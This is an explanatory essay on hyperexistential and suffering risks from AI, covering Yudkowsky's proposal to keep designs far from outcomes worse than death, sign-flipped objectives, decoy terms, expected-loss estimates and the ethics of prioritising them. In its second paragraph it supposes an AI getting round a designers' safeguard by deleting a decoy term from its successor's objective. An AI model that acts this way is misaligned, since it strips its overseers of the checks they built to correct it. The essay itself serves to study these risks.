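A *hyperexistential risk* is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed that designers should keep an AI so far from such outcomes that no small error could make it seek them.

An AI with a perfect description of human values, V, would fail this test, because flipping a single sign would make it pursue −V. The description would also help blackmailers by showing them which outcome the AI considers worst and wants above all to prevent, so they would know what to threaten.

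The designers could try to guard against a flipped sign by adding a decoy term W to the AI's objective, but Yudkowsky expects that an intelligent AI would find a way around it. W would make the worst possible event, by the AI's standards, a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the objective's sign flipped, the AI would then fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. However, nobody has a reason to write the string except that the AI's objective forbids it, so the AI could prevent the event by deleting W from its successor's objective. A better decoy would be a harmless event that was going to happen anyway, with a weight so small that the AI would spend little effort preventing it.

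He prefers that early AIs never contain a full description of human values. An AI built for limited tasks could avoid all side effects that its operators hadn't approved. People who label examples for it could give the same label to everything at least as bad as death. The table shows the effect with invented scores.

| Outcome | Full scale | Full scale reversed | Merged scale | Merged scale reversed |
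|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies | −100 | 100 | −100 | 100 |
| Everyone suffers without end | −10,000 | 10,000 | −100 | 100 |

A reversed AI using the full scale would choose endless suffering, but if it used the merged scale, death would score just as well, so it would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

Yudkowsky wants AI designs to stay far from any that could produce outcomes worse than death, which he considers easier than staying far from extinction because such outcomes are a much smaller set of possibilities. He thinks keeping the same distance from extinction is impossible, since an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that could destroy it. Engineers can only try to prevent that error, just as they prevent a calculator from answering −34 instead of 34.

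The merged scale has drawbacks. One reader of the entry pointed out that an AI forced to choose between extinction and something worse would have no preference, and that it would refuse to help a dying patient who begged for death. Another reader doubted that anyone could teach a machine what people value without also teaching it what they hate, since valuing something means preferring it to something else.

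Language models make the second reader's point harder to answer. They learn from human writing, which describes many kinds of torment in detail, and the "evil" persona vector suggests that a model can be quite close to a character who enjoys it. Developers can still apply the principle to the scores they use in training. For example, when OpenAI accidentally reversed a model's reward in 2019, training would have pushed the model less strongly toward explicit text if raters had scored such text no lower than a gloomy story.

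### An expected-loss calculation

We can compare a fairly likely disaster with a much less likely but worse one by multiplying the probability of each by its loss. The numbers in this example are invented, and the loss from everyone's death is set at 1. If there is a 10% chance that an indifferent superintelligence kills everyone, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If there is a 0.01% chance of a malevolent one, the expected loss is 0.0001 × L, where L is how many times worse than extinction that outcome would be. The two expected losses are equal when L is 1,000.

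The threshold depends heavily on how likely malice is. If the probability is 1%, malice matters as much as indifference once it is 10 times as bad as extinction, but if the probability is one in a million, malice has to be 100,000 times as bad.

L is just as uncertain, and it depends partly on moral judgement. Suppose extinction deprives each living person of 40 good years, and one year of torment cancels out ten good years. If everyone suffers for 109 years, like AM's prisoners, the loss per person is 40 + 1,090 = 1,130 good years, about 28 times the loss from extinction. L reaches 1,000 after about 4,000 years of torment. If a year of torment cancels out only one good year, reaching 1,000 takes about 40,000 years. If counting the lives of future generations makes extinction 100 times worse, it takes about 400,000 years even at the ten-to-one rate. But a machine that could create victims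 might need much less time. With a thousand victims for every person now alive, and the original assumptions, L would reach 1,000 in about four years.

Someone can therefore make malice look negligible or overwhelmingly important by choosing two numbers that nobody can measure.

### Published estimates

According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at one in a thousand or higher. That figure covers all s-risks, including the suffering of wild animals on other planets, so the probability of a malevolent AI could be far smaller. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor call s-risks comparable to extinction risks in probability and severity. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. These views are compatible if milder s-risks account for most of the probability.

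The most specific numbers come from an online discussion of OpenAI's accident, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. One commenter, who had reversed objectives by mistake many times, considered an AI that starts with no knowledge and learns from a reversed objective. The commenter put the chance that it would kill everyone before anybody noticed at less than one in a million, and didn't go lower only because very small probabilities are "super weird". Another participant lowered their estimate by a factor of ten after reading that developers would turn the system off. This person hadn't started with a figure but, when asked for one, guessed about 1 in 3,000, which implies a final estimate of about 1 in 30,000.

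These estimates rest on one harmless accident and a lot of intuition. If they all described the same event, and the risk from indifference were 10%, malice would have to be 100, 3,000 or 100,000 times as bad as extinction, depending on the estimate, for the two risks to matter equally. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom writes that no rigorous method can give precise probabilities for speculative scenarios like these, but that a risk isn't negligible just because it is hard to quantify.

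Althaus and Gloor argue that many unlikely routes to astronomical suffering could together make it fairly likely. Ten independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, do add up to about 1%. But if each has a 1 in a billion chance, the total is only 1 in 100 million, so having many routes can't make up for very small probabilities.

### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Critics object that this reasoning would let almost any imagined horror determine what people do. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to pay back an infinite amount tomorrow. If there is any chance that the stranger is telling the truth, a simple expected-value calculation favors handing over the money. Similarly, however unlikely a disaster is, someone can imagine it being bad enough to outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and Rozas accuses Baumann of overlooking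 it.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* replies that any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities is somewhat arbitrary, and that s-risks wouldn't fall below a sensible one. Cruelty and indifference have already caused enormous suffering, and new technology and larger populations could let them cause more. This argument is convincing for s-risks in general, because factory farming already causes suffering on a huge scale, but less convincing for a malevolent superintelligence, which would have to combine cruelty with a kind of power that nothing has ever had.

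A better reply is that a small probability deserves more attention if it comes from a known mechanism. The commenter who gave the lowest figure in the online discussion would also give a mugger who claimed to be God a one-in-a-million chance of telling the truth, and still wouldn't pay. But another commenter pointed out that a sign had already flipped at a major AI company. Aircraft designers work to keep some failures below one in a billion per hour of flight, and this isn't considered fanatical. Their case is easier, though, because aircraft fly so many hours that tiny chances add up to real crashes, which investigators can count.

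### Is suffering worse than extinction?

Nearly everyone would prefer a quick death to centuries of torture. The ethical dispute is about how much worse the torture is, and about what else people lose if humanity dies out.

On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so a malevolent AI would matter more than extinction at almost any probability. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, may think extinction would prevent so much future happiness that they should worry about it first. Knutsson, however, doesn't think a lifeless planet is a disaster, because nobody there is missing anything. He also argues that it is especially wrong to expose people to extreme suffering without their consent for somebody else's benefit. The victims in a terrible future would not be the people who would have enjoyed a good one. But people alive today don't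 consent to extinction either, and they would lose their own lives, so Knutsson's argument is stronger against creating a huge future population than against protecting the present one.

DiGiovanni discusses a possible compromise for people who are unsure which view is right. They could favour preventing extinction now, because if humanity survives, it can think more about ethics and change its priorities later. He answers that if AI took power and caused suffering, people would also have no chance to act on what they had learned.

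### Does it take effort from likelier dangers?

Even if indifference is much more likely than malice, whether researchers should work on it first depends on how much difference the work makes. Suppose one project cuts the risk from indifference from 10% to 9.9%, which reduces the expected loss by 0.001, and another halves a 0.01% risk of malice. If L is 1,000, the second project reduces the expected loss by 0.05, or 50 times as much. If L is 10, it reduces the expected loss by 0.0005, half as much as the first project.

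The same work can often reduce both dangers, since an AI that reliably does what its developers want is unlikely to harm people through either indifference or malice. DiGiovanni warns that it doesn't always reduce both, because better control over AI would also help a cruel owner, and partial success could produce a near miss. He thinks research on how AIs can bargain without threats or war is a more robust way to prevent astronomical suffering, and that too few people work on it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* adds that AI aligned with society's present values could lock in their flaws, including neglect of intense suffering.

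Some precautions against malice would take very little effort. A participant in the online discussion thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code would have caught OpenAI's bug. The more sceptical commenter replied that warning AI researchers about flipped signs would mainly convince them that people who worry about AI are crazy, doing more harm than good even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The participant conceded that the warning would have to be subtler, but still thought the problem was vastly easier to solve than alignment in general.
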